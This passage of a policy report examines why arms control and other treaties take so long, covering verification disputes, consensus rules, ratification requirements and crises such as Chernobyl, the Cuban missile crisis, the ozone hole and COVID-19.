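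In 1995, members began negotiating a protocol to add the missing compliance checks. Under this additional treaty, they would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, receive visits, and face an investigation if another member accused them. They disagreed about which sites to declare, how freely inspectors could choose where to go, and how many votes should be needed to start or stop an investigation. Drug companies feared that visits would expose their trade secrets. Several developing countries, including Iran, also wanted members to stop restricting exports of biological equipment to one another, but Western governments refused.

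In the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a compromise text. The United States rejected it that July, and the talks collapsed. American officials said that the protocol would not catch cheats but would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. Both complaints could be true. A fermenter can grow a vaccine one week and a weapon the next, so an occasional visit may miss the weapon and still reveal how the company makes its vaccine.

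The United States had secret biodefence work to protect. That September, American journalists revealed that the government had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts to see how easily terrorists could do the same. According to a history of the Soviet programme cited by Coe and Vaynman, the United States had already given up the chance of routine inspections in Russia in the 1990s, mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

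Members did not return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group. Its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures" (UN, 2026). The group works by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that most delegations broadly support the draft, while Iran and Russia have raised objections at recent sessions. In August 2026 the United States also raised questions about the term "legally-binding".

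By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, to 93.5 per cent of the draft report, including nearly all of the passage on verification. But that passage only describes what future discussions of verification might cover. A quarter of a century after the protocol failed, members are still some way from negotiating inspections. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes a warning from the Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The group has scheduled its last session for 7 to 11 December 2026. If it succeeds, its recommendations will go to a conference of all members in 2027.

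### Which methods were ready

Nuclear treaties have a better record. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that their strongest inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency began by inspecting research reactors and later covered all of a state's declared nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to the more important long-range ones.

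| Method | Treaty | When it was ready |
|---|---|---|
| Counting silos and submarines by satellite | SALT I | Before the talks |
| Scanning missiles at a factory gate | INF Treaty | Designed between and during rounds of talks |
| Measuring nuclear material at declared sites | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Partly before, but members agreed the full system only after the treaty was in force |
| Finding secret nuclear sites | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Strengthened in 1997, 27 years after the treaty entered into force |

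The last method improved after it failed in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments responded by giving the agency wider powers. According to Baker, the strongest system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. But these systems have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and the record would not include a violation that nobody noticed.

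A treaty need not wait until its method of checking compliance is fully developed, which can take decades. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted an incomplete system and improved it later. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention also hoped to improve theirs, but they had no inspectors or agency to build on.

### Does a treaty need trust?

The INF Treaty suggests that rivals can disarm without first trusting each other. Washington and Moscow negotiated it as enemies and developed some of the methods for checking compliance during the negotiations. An analysis published by War on the Rocks similarly concludes that arms control is possible when relations are tense. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can enable rivals to agree.

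On this view, governments should start talking before they know how to verify a deal. During negotiations, experts learn which secrets the other side wants to protect, and this gives engineers a specific problem to solve. In Coe and Vaynman's model, too, enough monitoring makes it unnecessary to trust the other side to comply. But the state under inspection still has to trust the inspectors not to pass on what they see, and Iraq's experience with inspectors gives it reason to hesitate.

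Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before questions of enforcement matter, and that today they do not appear to be. If so, better inspection technology would not be enough to bring them to negotiate.

The other objection is that detection achieves little if nobody acts on it. An occasional paper from NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, says that Washington is usually reluctant to respond seriously to violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The end of the INF Treaty partly supports this. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. In the model, punishment automatically follows detection, so τ should be the chance that the other side both notices and responds.

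### Obstacle or pretext?

A government that does not want a treaty can demand inspections that it knows the other side will refuse. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have thought safe for itself, expecting a Soviet refusal to give it the moral high ground. A government may also want a treaty only on terms that favour it. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three reasons to negotiate (disarmament, stability and advantage) and shows that the Nixon administration combined them in the talks that limited missile defences. A demand for inspections could serve any of the three.

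Public statements do little to distinguish a real obstacle from a pretext, because a government would say much the same in either case. Private records are better evidence. The Admiralty's fears about empty stores, for example, appear in confidential cabinet papers, where it had no foreign audience to mislead. The choice of which inspections to resist can also help reveal a state's motive. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to places where Saddam was vulnerable. That suggests a fear of assassination more strongly than a blanket refusal would, although a state might also hide weapons in those places.

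A government's response to a technical fix is the most convincing evidence of whether its objection to inspections was sincere. If it objects that inspectors would see too much, and engineers find a way to show them less, a sincere government should soften its position, as both superpowers did over the INF Treaty. A government that raises a new objection instead probably had another reason from the start. Spending is also a sign of sincerity, since a state that pays for years of research into inspection methods presumably expects to use them.

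The American rejection of the biological weapons protocol gives mixed results on these tests. The United States named specific harms and had secret projects that inspectors might have exposed. But it rejected the whole approach instead of asking for different inspections, which suggests that better inspections alone would not have won its support.

Trial inspections could show how often inspectors find violations and how many unrelated secrets they learn, the two quantities on which Coe and Vaynman's trade-off depends. Governments could plant signs of a mock weapons programme in some laboratories and drug factories but not in others, then send in inspectors who don't know which sites have them. If the inspectors found most of the violations and learned little else, a government could no longer credibly refuse inspections by claiming that they don't work or that they reveal too much.

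## How do the number of parties, consensus rules and ratification add time?

Even governments that agree on limits and inspections can lose years to procedure. A large conference has more demands to reconcile than a small one, and under a consensus rule any member can block agreement. After signing, many governments still need their legislature's approval. The evidence that procedure itself causes delay is strongest for ratification. The evidence that having more states slows negotiations is strong for trade but weak for arms control.

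### More states at the table

Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, measured how long governments took to negotiate 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news reports for the day governments announced talks and the day they reached a deal. Talks lasted 28 months on average. They used a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that talks will end on a given day if they have not already ended.

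The coefficient on the natural logarithm of the number of countries was −0.642, with a standard error of 0.13, so doubling the number of countries multiplies the daily chance of a deal by about 0.64. Going from two countries to ten multiplies it by 0.36. Talks that spanned several regions had about half the daily chance of talks within one region. Richer countries and those that traded more finished sooner. The effect of the number of countries held in most of the checks. It became much less certain when the study controlled at the same time for whether the European Union, the United States or another trade bloc took part, probably because a bloc brings many countries with it.

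World trade talks have also grown longer as more countries joined. The first round, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months, while the Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months. But the Dillon Round of the early 1960s took 22 months with 26 participants, only three more than in 1947, so something besides the number of participants was slowing the talks.

In *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union*, Häge used a simulation to explore why larger groups might be slower. In the Council, ministers from the member states vote on EU laws. Each simulated government starts with a preferred policy and tries to join a group big enough to block a decision, because only then will the final compromise reflect its views. With 27 members and a threshold of 72 per cent, a law needs 20 votes, so eight members can block it. In each round, a government may move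 to the nearest position with at least as many supporters as its current one. It is more likely to move if it is impatient and the position is close to its own, or if the others are about to outvote it.

Häge ran the model 100 times for each combination of settings, with between 6 and 30 members. The number of rounds rose almost linearly with the number of members, because more of them were needed to form a blocking group. Impatience shortened the talks a great deal. The spread of opinion made little difference, and dividing the members into two opposed camps made none. This last result depends largely on the model's assumption that once every member belongs to a blocking group, the groups compromise immediately, however far apart they are.

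The number of states that would have to give something up is probably a better guide to the length of arms talks than the number of delegations. The compromise between two camps has often been the slowest part. START took the United States and the Soviet Union nine years with nobody else in the talks, whereas a UN committee of 28 states settled the Outer Space Treaty in about six months. In trade talks, nearly every country has a market to open, so each new one brings its own demands. Most members of a weapons treaty do not have the weapon, but they can still add time by asking for something in return for signing, as the non-nuclear states did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

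### One objection is enough

A consensus rule gives every participant a veto. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) argue that threats can explain why this causes delay even when everyone would gain from a deal and nobody would want to veto it.

In their model, *n* governments divide a gain worth 1. At the start of each round, every government can name a minimum share and vow to reject anything less. Hanken School of Economics' *New study reveals why unanimity rule causes conflict and delays* gives the example of politicians who publicly threaten a veto, which makes accepting less politically damaging. Each threat holds with probability ρ; otherwise, the government finds an excuse to drop it. One government, chosen at random, then proposes a division and the others vote. If the proposal fails, they start again with new threats, and the delay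 makes the gain worth less.

Under majority rule, the proposer leaves out any government that demands too much and seeks the vote of one that demands less. Governments therefore compete by lowering their demands until none asks for more than it could expect to get by waiting, and they agree in the first round. The same happens when all governments but one must agree. Under unanimity, the proposer needs every vote, so a government can gain by making a tough threat.

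Suppose three governments need unanimity, threats hold 80 per cent of the time, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 per cent (δ = 0.9). If all of them make the toughest threats that are worth making, each expects to end up with

*v = (1 − ρ²) / (3[1 − δρ²]) = 0.28*

and demands 1 − 2δv = 0.49, although an equal share would be a third. The proposer can afford one such demand but not two, so there is a deal only if at least one of the other governments drops its threat. That has a probability of 36 per cent in each round. On average they need 2.8 rounds, and the delay costs them about 15 per cent of the gain.

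Three governments could also make milder demands and agree at once. This is harder to sustain in a larger group because at least one government is more likely to back down, which tempts each of the others to raise its demand and take what that government gives up. Immediate agreement is possible only if ρ is at least (½)^(1/(n − 2)). The table shows the fastest outcome the model allows under unanimity when threats hold 90 per cent of the time and all governments make the same demand.

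| Governments | Threats that must fail before there is a deal | Chance of a deal in each round | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 57% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2 | 23% | 4.4 |
| 11 | 3 | 7% | 14 |
| 12 | 4 | 2% | 54 |

These numbers are only illustrative. For forty governments, the same calculation implies that agreement is practically impossible, yet the Conference on Disarmament adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention by consensus with about that many members. Real delegations negotiate in blocs, share some goals, and rarely make threats independently of each other. The more useful result is the contrast between unanimity and every other rule, which also appears in the published version, *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (2025). Some evidence from outside the model supports this contrast. According to Häge, researchers who disagree about methods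 agree that the EU passes laws faster when the Council can decide by majority.

Miettinen and Vanberg also find that meeting more often can help. When the next round is only days away, a proposer loses little by refusing an excessive demand, so governments have less reason to make one. This supports Britain's 1989 proposal to hold the chemical weapons talks all year round. But even with very frequent meetings, governments can get stuck if each expects the others to be stubborn.

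### Fissile material

The Conference on Disarmament now has 65 members. They need consensus to set up a committee, give it a mandate, agree on its timetable and adopt a treaty. Committees lapse at the end of each year, so any member can stop a negotiation every January by objecting to the programme of work.

The treaties the Conference has not negotiated include a ban on producing fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear weapon explode. The UN General Assembly called for such a treaty in December 1993, without a vote. In March 1995 the Conference agreed on a mandate, which left open whether the treaty should also cover material that states already had. It did not set up a committee until August 1998, and the committee met for a few weeks before the session ended.

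For most of the next decade, members disagreed about what else to negotiate. China wanted talks on weapons in space at the same time, and the United States refused. In May 2009 the Conference adopted a programme of work that included the fissile material treaty. Pakistan accepted it but then blocked the decisions needed to carry it out, and the talks have never started.

Pakistan objects because India has a larger stock of fissile material, and a ban on new production would make that lead permanent. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their trade restrictions, and Pakistan argued that India could run its power stations on imported uranium and save its own for weapons. Pakistan wants any treaty to cover existing stocks as well.

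This looks like the kind of threat in the model, but in the model every government would gain from a deal. Pakistan may prefer no treaty to any treaty that India would accept. It is also hard to know how many other governments are relieved that Pakistan objects. When the General Assembly voted in 2012 to have a group of experts study the treaty, only Pakistan voted against. But supporting a study commits a government to very little, and a country that would rather keep producing has no need to say so while another country is blocking the talks.

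### Why states keep the rule

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in the 1960s that requiring more votes slows decisions but makes it harder for a majority to harm the people it outvotes. Miettinen and Vanberg deliberately leave out this second effect, and they warn that it could be a reason to keep unanimity.

Countries have an especially good reason to want consensus when the subject is weapons. A country that loses a vote on product standards may lose some money, but one that loses a vote on its deterrent may think it has lost its protection against invasion. The states with the most weapons are also the most likely to stay away from a forum where others could outvote them. Campaigners have sometimes moved treaty negotiations out of consensus forums, but the states with the most weapons have often refused to join the resulting treaties.

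A vote on a treaty text, however, does not bind anyone. A state that loses the vote can refuse to sign, whereas an EU member that is outvoted on a law must still follow it. Letting a majority adopt a text is therefore less dangerous than the comparison with a legislature suggests, although a state that stays out may still come under pressure to comply. The case for consensus is also weaker for decisions about whether to start talks. A rule that let talks start despite one member's objection might have opened the fissile material talks without forcing Pakistan to accept anything. But those talks could well have produced a treaty without Pakistan, which would have given India a good excuse to stay out too.

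### Approval at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game on two levels. Governments bargain with each other, and each also bargains at home with the legislators, ministries and interest groups whose support it needs. A country's "win-set" was his term for the set of agreements that could win approval at home.

Suppose two countries are negotiating a limit on missiles. One legislature would approve any limit from 500 to 900, and the other any limit from 800 to 1,500. Only a limit between 800 and 900 can pass in both. If the second country requires a larger majority and its range shrinks to between 1,000 and 1,500, no treaty can pass, even if both presidents would sign one at 850.

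A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject anything more generous. Some governments therefore stir up public support for a tough position. Putnam warned, in a passage that Miettinen and Vanberg quote, that this can permanently change voters' attitudes and make a later compromise harder to ratify. The tactic can therefore slow both the negotiations and ratification.

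The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators can stop any treaty. Because neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, a president nearly always needs votes from the other party.

Haftel and Thompson (2011), in *Delayed Ratification*, measured how such rules affect the time between signature and entry into force. They studied 2,595 bilateral investment treaties signed between 1959 and 2007. In these treaties, two countries promise to protect each other's investors. The texts are so alike that if one treaty takes six months to enter into force and another takes ten years, the difference probably lies in the countries.

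The study scored each country's formal requirements from 0, if the legislature has no vote, to 3, if a chamber must approve by more than a simple majority, as in the United States. Each treaty received the score of the stricter country. The model predicted that almost all treaties with a score of 0 would be in force within five years, compared with about half of those with a score of 2, which means a simple majority in both chambers. Treaties also took longer when more people or institutions could block a government's policies, even if they had no formal vote on the treaty.

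Half of the investment treaties were in force within two years, but almost a quarter were still not in force at the end of 2007, according to *The Politics of Investment Treaty Ratification*, a summary published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Brazil had signed fourteen and ratified none. American officials told Haftel and Thompson that they opened talks only when they expected ratification, and the researchers report that a partner's failure to ratify usually came as a surprise. This fits their finding that treaties entered into force faster between countries with more predictable politics and larger economies, whose governments can better find out in advance what the other country's legislature will accept.

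The investment treaties that Haftel and Thompson studied get little news coverage, and each involves only two countries. They expect more resistance to treaties that demand bigger changes. In a treaty with many parties, a government may also sign with no intention of ratifying, or delay ratifying to win concessions from those that already have. Their results are good evidence that approval rules slow ratification, but for these reasons they probably understate how long it can take to ratify an arms control treaty.

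### The Comprehensive Test Ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small, including the underground tests that a 1963 treaty had left legal. By the end of 1992 Russia and the United States had stopped testing, and talks on a complete ban opened at the Conference on Disarmament in January 1994. Much of the technical work was already under way, because since 1976 a group of scientists attached to the Conference and its predecessor had been studying how to detect underground explosions with a worldwide network of seismic stations.

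In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty set a deadline of 1996 for the test ban. Some nuclear powers still wanted to allow very small explosions, until France and the United States supported a complete ban that August. China wanted an exception for peaceful explosions, for example to dig canals, and dropped this demand in June 1996. Both France and China carried out their last tests during the talks.

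The hardest remaining question was which states had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. Britain, China and Russia did not want to be bound while India, Israel and Pakistan remained free to test. The chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, produced a text that required ratification by 44 named states. These were the states that had taken part in the Conference's work in 1996 and had nuclear power stations or research reactors. India had already announced that it would not sign, because the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by a fixed date. It saw the list as an attempt to pressure it into joining, and in August it blocked the text.

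Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Getting around India's objection had taken about three weeks, but the list remained in the treaty, so India could still stop it from entering into force.

President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, and sent it to the Senate a year later. The Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, did not act on it for two years. Republican leaders then scheduled a vote at less than two weeks' notice and went ahead with it even though 62 senators asked for a postponement. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small tests and feared that American warheads would become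 unreliable without testing.

More than 170 states have now ratified, but the treaty is still not in force in 2026 because nine of the 44 are missing.

| Position in 2026 | States on the list of 44 |
|---|---|
| Ratified | 35 states, including Britain and France |
| Signed but not ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

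The treaty has had some effect even though it is not in force. After the Indian and Pakistani tests of May 1998, only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion up to the end of 2025. A provisional organisation in Vienna runs around 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six North Korean tests.

But the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary said the tests planned at that point would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in June 2020. China denied it, and the organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with such a test. An inspection might have helped settle the dispute, but neither country has ratified the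 treaty that would allow one.

### Rules or reluctance?

A rule causes delay if the same governments, with the same aims, would have finished sooner under a different rule. Otherwise, the delay comes from at least one government's unwillingness to agree, and the rule only makes that visible.

By this test, the Senate's two-thirds requirement did not defeat the test ban in 1999. The treaty failed to win even a simple majority, although some senators might have voted differently after a longer debate. The list of 44 probably did delay the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, from any states, and the test ban had about that many by the end of 2000. Under that rule it would probably have entered into force in 2001, and its members could have had inspections for the past 25 years, although it still would not have bound China, India or the United States.

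The list of states that must ratify the test ban before it takes effect may also have made some governments less willing to ratify. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention only when further delay would have left it outside the new organisation at the start. The test ban puts no such pressure on the listed states, because it cannot take effect without them. However, the nuclear powers that insisted on the list might never have accepted a treaty that could bind them but not India.

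The fissile material treaty is a clearer case of reluctance. The consensus rule has kept the talks from opening, but a vote to open them would not have stopped Pakistan from producing plutonium. For investment treaties, the rules do seem to cause much of the delay, since countries with stricter ratification requirements take longer to ratify nearly identical texts. Even so, some governments may be having second thoughts. Ye (2016) argues in *Bilateral Investment Treaties* that states reassess the costs after signing, as they watch the legal claims that investors bring under such treaties. In those cases, slow ratification reflects a change of mind, and a treaty binding from signature would have committed the state before it reconsidered.

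One country's ratification rule can also delay another country. Many observers believe China is waiting for the United States to ratify the test ban first. If they are right, 67 votes in the Senate would secure two of the nine missing ratifications, but this is untested because the United States has not ratified.

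## When has a crisis led quickly to a treaty?

Of six well-known crises, only the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the Cuban missile crisis led to a treaty within a year. Officials had drafted much of each treaty before the crisis, and each let governments keep doing most of what they valued. The discovery of the ozone hole led to a more demanding treaty in 28 months. COVID-19 led to an agreement after more than five years, and part of it is still missing. The nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima led to no comparable treaty.

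### Chernobyl

Early on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine during a safety test. The wind carried radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours, and no treaty obliged it to. On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden detected radiation that had not come from their own plant. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening, after Swedish diplomats asked about it.

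On 5 May 1986 the leaders of seven large industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo, called for a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents. Nine days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international warning system in his first public speech about the Chernobyl disaster. On 21 May the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to bring experts together. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed by consensus on two draft conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance.

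Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two nuclear accident conventions on 26 September 1986, exactly five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The convention on early notification needed the consent of only three states, and three gave it on the day of signing, so it entered into force on 27 October. The convention on assistance entered into force in February 1987. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by comparison, needed 65 ratifications.

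The experts had earlier work to draw on. In 1983 and 1984 the IAEA had developed guidelines on mutual assistance after a nuclear accident and on which events to report to other countries, according to a footnote in *International Atomic Energy Agency* (1986), a reprint of the two conventions. The guidelines were voluntary, but they covered many of the same subjects as the conventions.

The experts also finished drafting before they had a full account of the accident. Soviet scientists gave that account at a review meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August, which began ten days after the drafting ended. Everyone knew where the radiation had come from, and that was enough to draft a treaty on reporting accidents without knowing why the reactor had exploded.

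The notification convention applies when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. The country where the accident happens must immediately tell the IAEA and the states at risk. It must then supply the data it has, such as radiation measurements, weather forecasts and the protective steps it has taken. The convention covers all nuclear reactors, as well as fuel plants, waste and transport, but not nuclear weapons. States may report other kinds of accidents, and the five recognised nuclear powers said they would.

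The notification convention sets no level of radiation at which the duty begins, so the country where an accident happens largely decides whether it matters to other countries. A government that wanted to hide an accident could still claim that the release was too small to report. The assistance convention is weaker still, because a state that receives a request must promptly decide and say whether it can help, but it does not have to help.

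Neither convention sets safety standards, requires any reactor to close or provides for inspections of power stations. The Soviet Union restarted one of the three remaining reactors at Chernobyl within days of the vote in Vienna, and the last of them ran until December 2000.

Countries that wanted nuclear power also had their own reason to agree. A promise to report accidents might reassure the public, and it cost far less than rebuilding reactors. Indonesia's delegate told the special session that Chernobyl had dealt nuclear energy a near-fatal blow, according to the IAEA's record of the debate.

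Rules on running reactors safely took much longer. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, more than eight years after the accident. It requires each member to have a regulator and to report on the safety of its civil nuclear power stations to the other members, who can question the report. Even then, states did not agree to compulsory inspections or penalties.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

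The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. About half of the reactor's core melted, but little radioactive material escaped, and it did no detectable harm in other countries. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The impact of the major nuclear power plant accidents* (2019) describes the accident mainly as an event that affected the American nuclear industry and its regulator.

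The United States changed how it trained operators and planned for emergencies, and American power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The IAEA created teams to review safety at power stations when governments invited them, and in the following years it wrote the guidelines that negotiators used after Chernobyl. No government seems to have pressed hard for a treaty. The United States could correct the faults by itself.

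On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power that cooled the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of them melted down. Burns (2012) notes in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* that the disaster released less radioactive material than Chernobyl but was the only nuclear power accident to involve several reactors. Much of the material blew out over the Pacific, so neighbouring countries suffered far less than Europe had in 1986.

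When the Fukushima nuclear accident happened in 2011, states already had treaties on accident notification, emergency assistance and nuclear safety. The IAEA's members approved a voluntary action plan that September, and the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety held an extraordinary meeting in August 2012 to discuss the accident's implications.

Switzerland then proposed an amendment to the convention. It would have required members to design new power stations to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and to upgrade existing ones towards the same goal. Upgrading old reactors can be very expensive, and several countries, including the United States, opposed the amendment. In February 2015 the parties instead adopted the goal in a declaration that is not legally binding.

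Fukushima helped bring an older treaty into force. A 1997 convention on compensation for nuclear accidents could not take effect until its members had enough combined reactor capacity. Japan supplied the missing capacity by joining in January 2015.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The two countries came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to remove them. During the crisis he and President Kennedy communicated through slow diplomatic messages and even public radio broadcasts.

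On 20 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. It began working on 30 August. The United States had already suggested better communication between governments in April 1962, before the crisis, as part of a much larger disarmament plan. The hotline was also easy to agree to because it limited no weapons, needed no Senate vote and did not oblige either leader to answer.

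Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States then signed a more substantial agreement, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, on 5 August 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In *The fallacies of the arms control debate in times of tension*, Sonde (2023) traces the treaty to the sobering effect of the missile crisis and argues that tension often prompts states to pursue arms control.

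The three governments signed just over nine months after the crisis ended, which seems to support this, but they had been discussing a test ban since 1958. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out how to detect explosions, and formal talks opened on 31 October. The treaty took almost five years from the start of formal talks.

Negotiators spent most of that time on underground tests. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. Britain and the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, while the Soviet Union saw inspections as a cover for spying. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. The United States reduced its demand to seven, and neither side compromised further.

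The three governments settled the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. In April 1959, President Eisenhower had suggested banning only atmospheric tests. On 27 August 1962, two months before the missile crisis, Britain and the United States proposed a complete draft treaty that did not ban underground tests or require international inspections. The Soviet Union rejected it. On 2 July 1963, Khrushchev announced that he would now accept such a ban. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished on 25 July. The Senate consented by 80 votes to 19 in September, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October.

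Khrushchev accepted an idea he had earlier refused. The missile crisis probably contributed to this change, but other things happened in between. Both superpowers finished large series of atmospheric tests in late 1962. Soviet relations with China, which was working on its own bomb and opposed the treaty, broke down publicly in the summer of 1963. Public fear of fallout had also been growing since the 1950s. Khrushchev's offer of inspections in December 1962 may be better evidence of the crisis's effect than the treaty, because he made it within two months of the crisis.

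The Partial Test Ban reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the arms race. Both superpowers continued testing underground, where about three quarters of all nuclear tests to date have taken place.

### The ozone hole

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, argues that major change in global institutions "requires crisis" and cites the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as an example of swift action. The protocol came fairly soon after the discovery of the ozone hole, but the science and the diplomacy both began much earlier.

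In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The UN Environment Programme opened talks on a treaty in January 1982, and on 22 March 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information but did not limit CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict CFC sprays, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, so the states left limits on CFCs for a later protocol.

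On 16 May 1985, eight weeks after states adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty on protecting the ozone layer, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Talks on a protocol began in December 1986, and states adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. That was 28 months after the report, but more than five and a half years after the first treaty talks. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989.

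States adopted the protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole, so the popular account of it as a response to proven damage is also misleading. Scientists had strong reasons to suspect CFCs, but research aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements over Antarctica, and the researchers announced the first results two weeks after the adoption. Negotiators relied mainly on forecasts of global ozone loss. A clear danger from CFCs was apparently enough for states to agree, even though the cause of the hole, the most alarming sign of damage, was still uncertain.

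Industry was only partly ready to replace CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could support international limits and could develop substitutes within several years if regulation created a market for them. Most substitutes were not yet on sale. The Montreal Protocol therefore required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s, rather than end it immediately, and gave developing countries ten more years.

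The cuts were still a bigger burden than a duty to report accidents, but they fell on an industry that could adapt. The United States had asked for cuts of about 95 per cent and the European Community had at first wanted only a freeze, but both accepted 50 per cent.

### COVID-19

COVID-19 killed at least 20 million people and cost the world economy more than $10 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026). That is far more harm than any of the other five crises caused, yet the resulting agreement has been the slowest.

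When the World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020, it had a permanent staff, almost every country as a member and binding rules on reporting outbreaks. Its members still took 22 months to begin the treaty process. *The World Together* (2021), a decision of the World Health Assembly, the WHO's highest governing body, set up a negotiating body on 1 December 2021. The negotiators held 13 formal rounds, missed a deadline in May 2024 and finished their text on 16 April 2025, according to IISD (2025), a research institute based in Canada.

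The World Health Assembly's committee approved the Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it by consensus on 20 May 2025. Governments reached agreement by postponing the hardest question, which was how countries would share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and what they would receive in return. An annex will set out those terms.

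Rich countries want scientists to have quick and open access to pathogen data. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, which helped companies start work on vaccines almost at once. Many poorer countries remember that rich ones then bought most of the early doses, so they want firm guarantees that if they share a sample, they will receive the vaccines and drugs that companies make from it.

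KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that rich countries have accepted that 20 per cent of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to the WHO, but they object to making such obligations a condition of using viruses' genetic data. Under one proposal, only users who registered and signed a contract with the WHO could access the database containing this data. Some scientists say this would slow research, because they often need to combine a virus's genetic data with other data, such as data on human proteins.

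James Love, who runs the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, suggests leaving the data open and requiring a contract only when a company wants to sell a product. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, a group that supports the poorer countries' position, answers that those countries would have lost their bargaining power by then. A company that already had its vaccine could refuse to sign.

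No state has signed the agreement, despite the headline on KBIA's report. It opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 states must then ratify it. The annex was due in May 2026, but on 1 May the WHO (2026) announced that its members needed more time, and the Assembly extended the talks by up to a year.

At the eighth meeting, in September 2026, delegates again failed to reach consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the Third World Network, found that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. This fits Fearon's model, since the terms would last and the losses from waiting seem small between pandemics.

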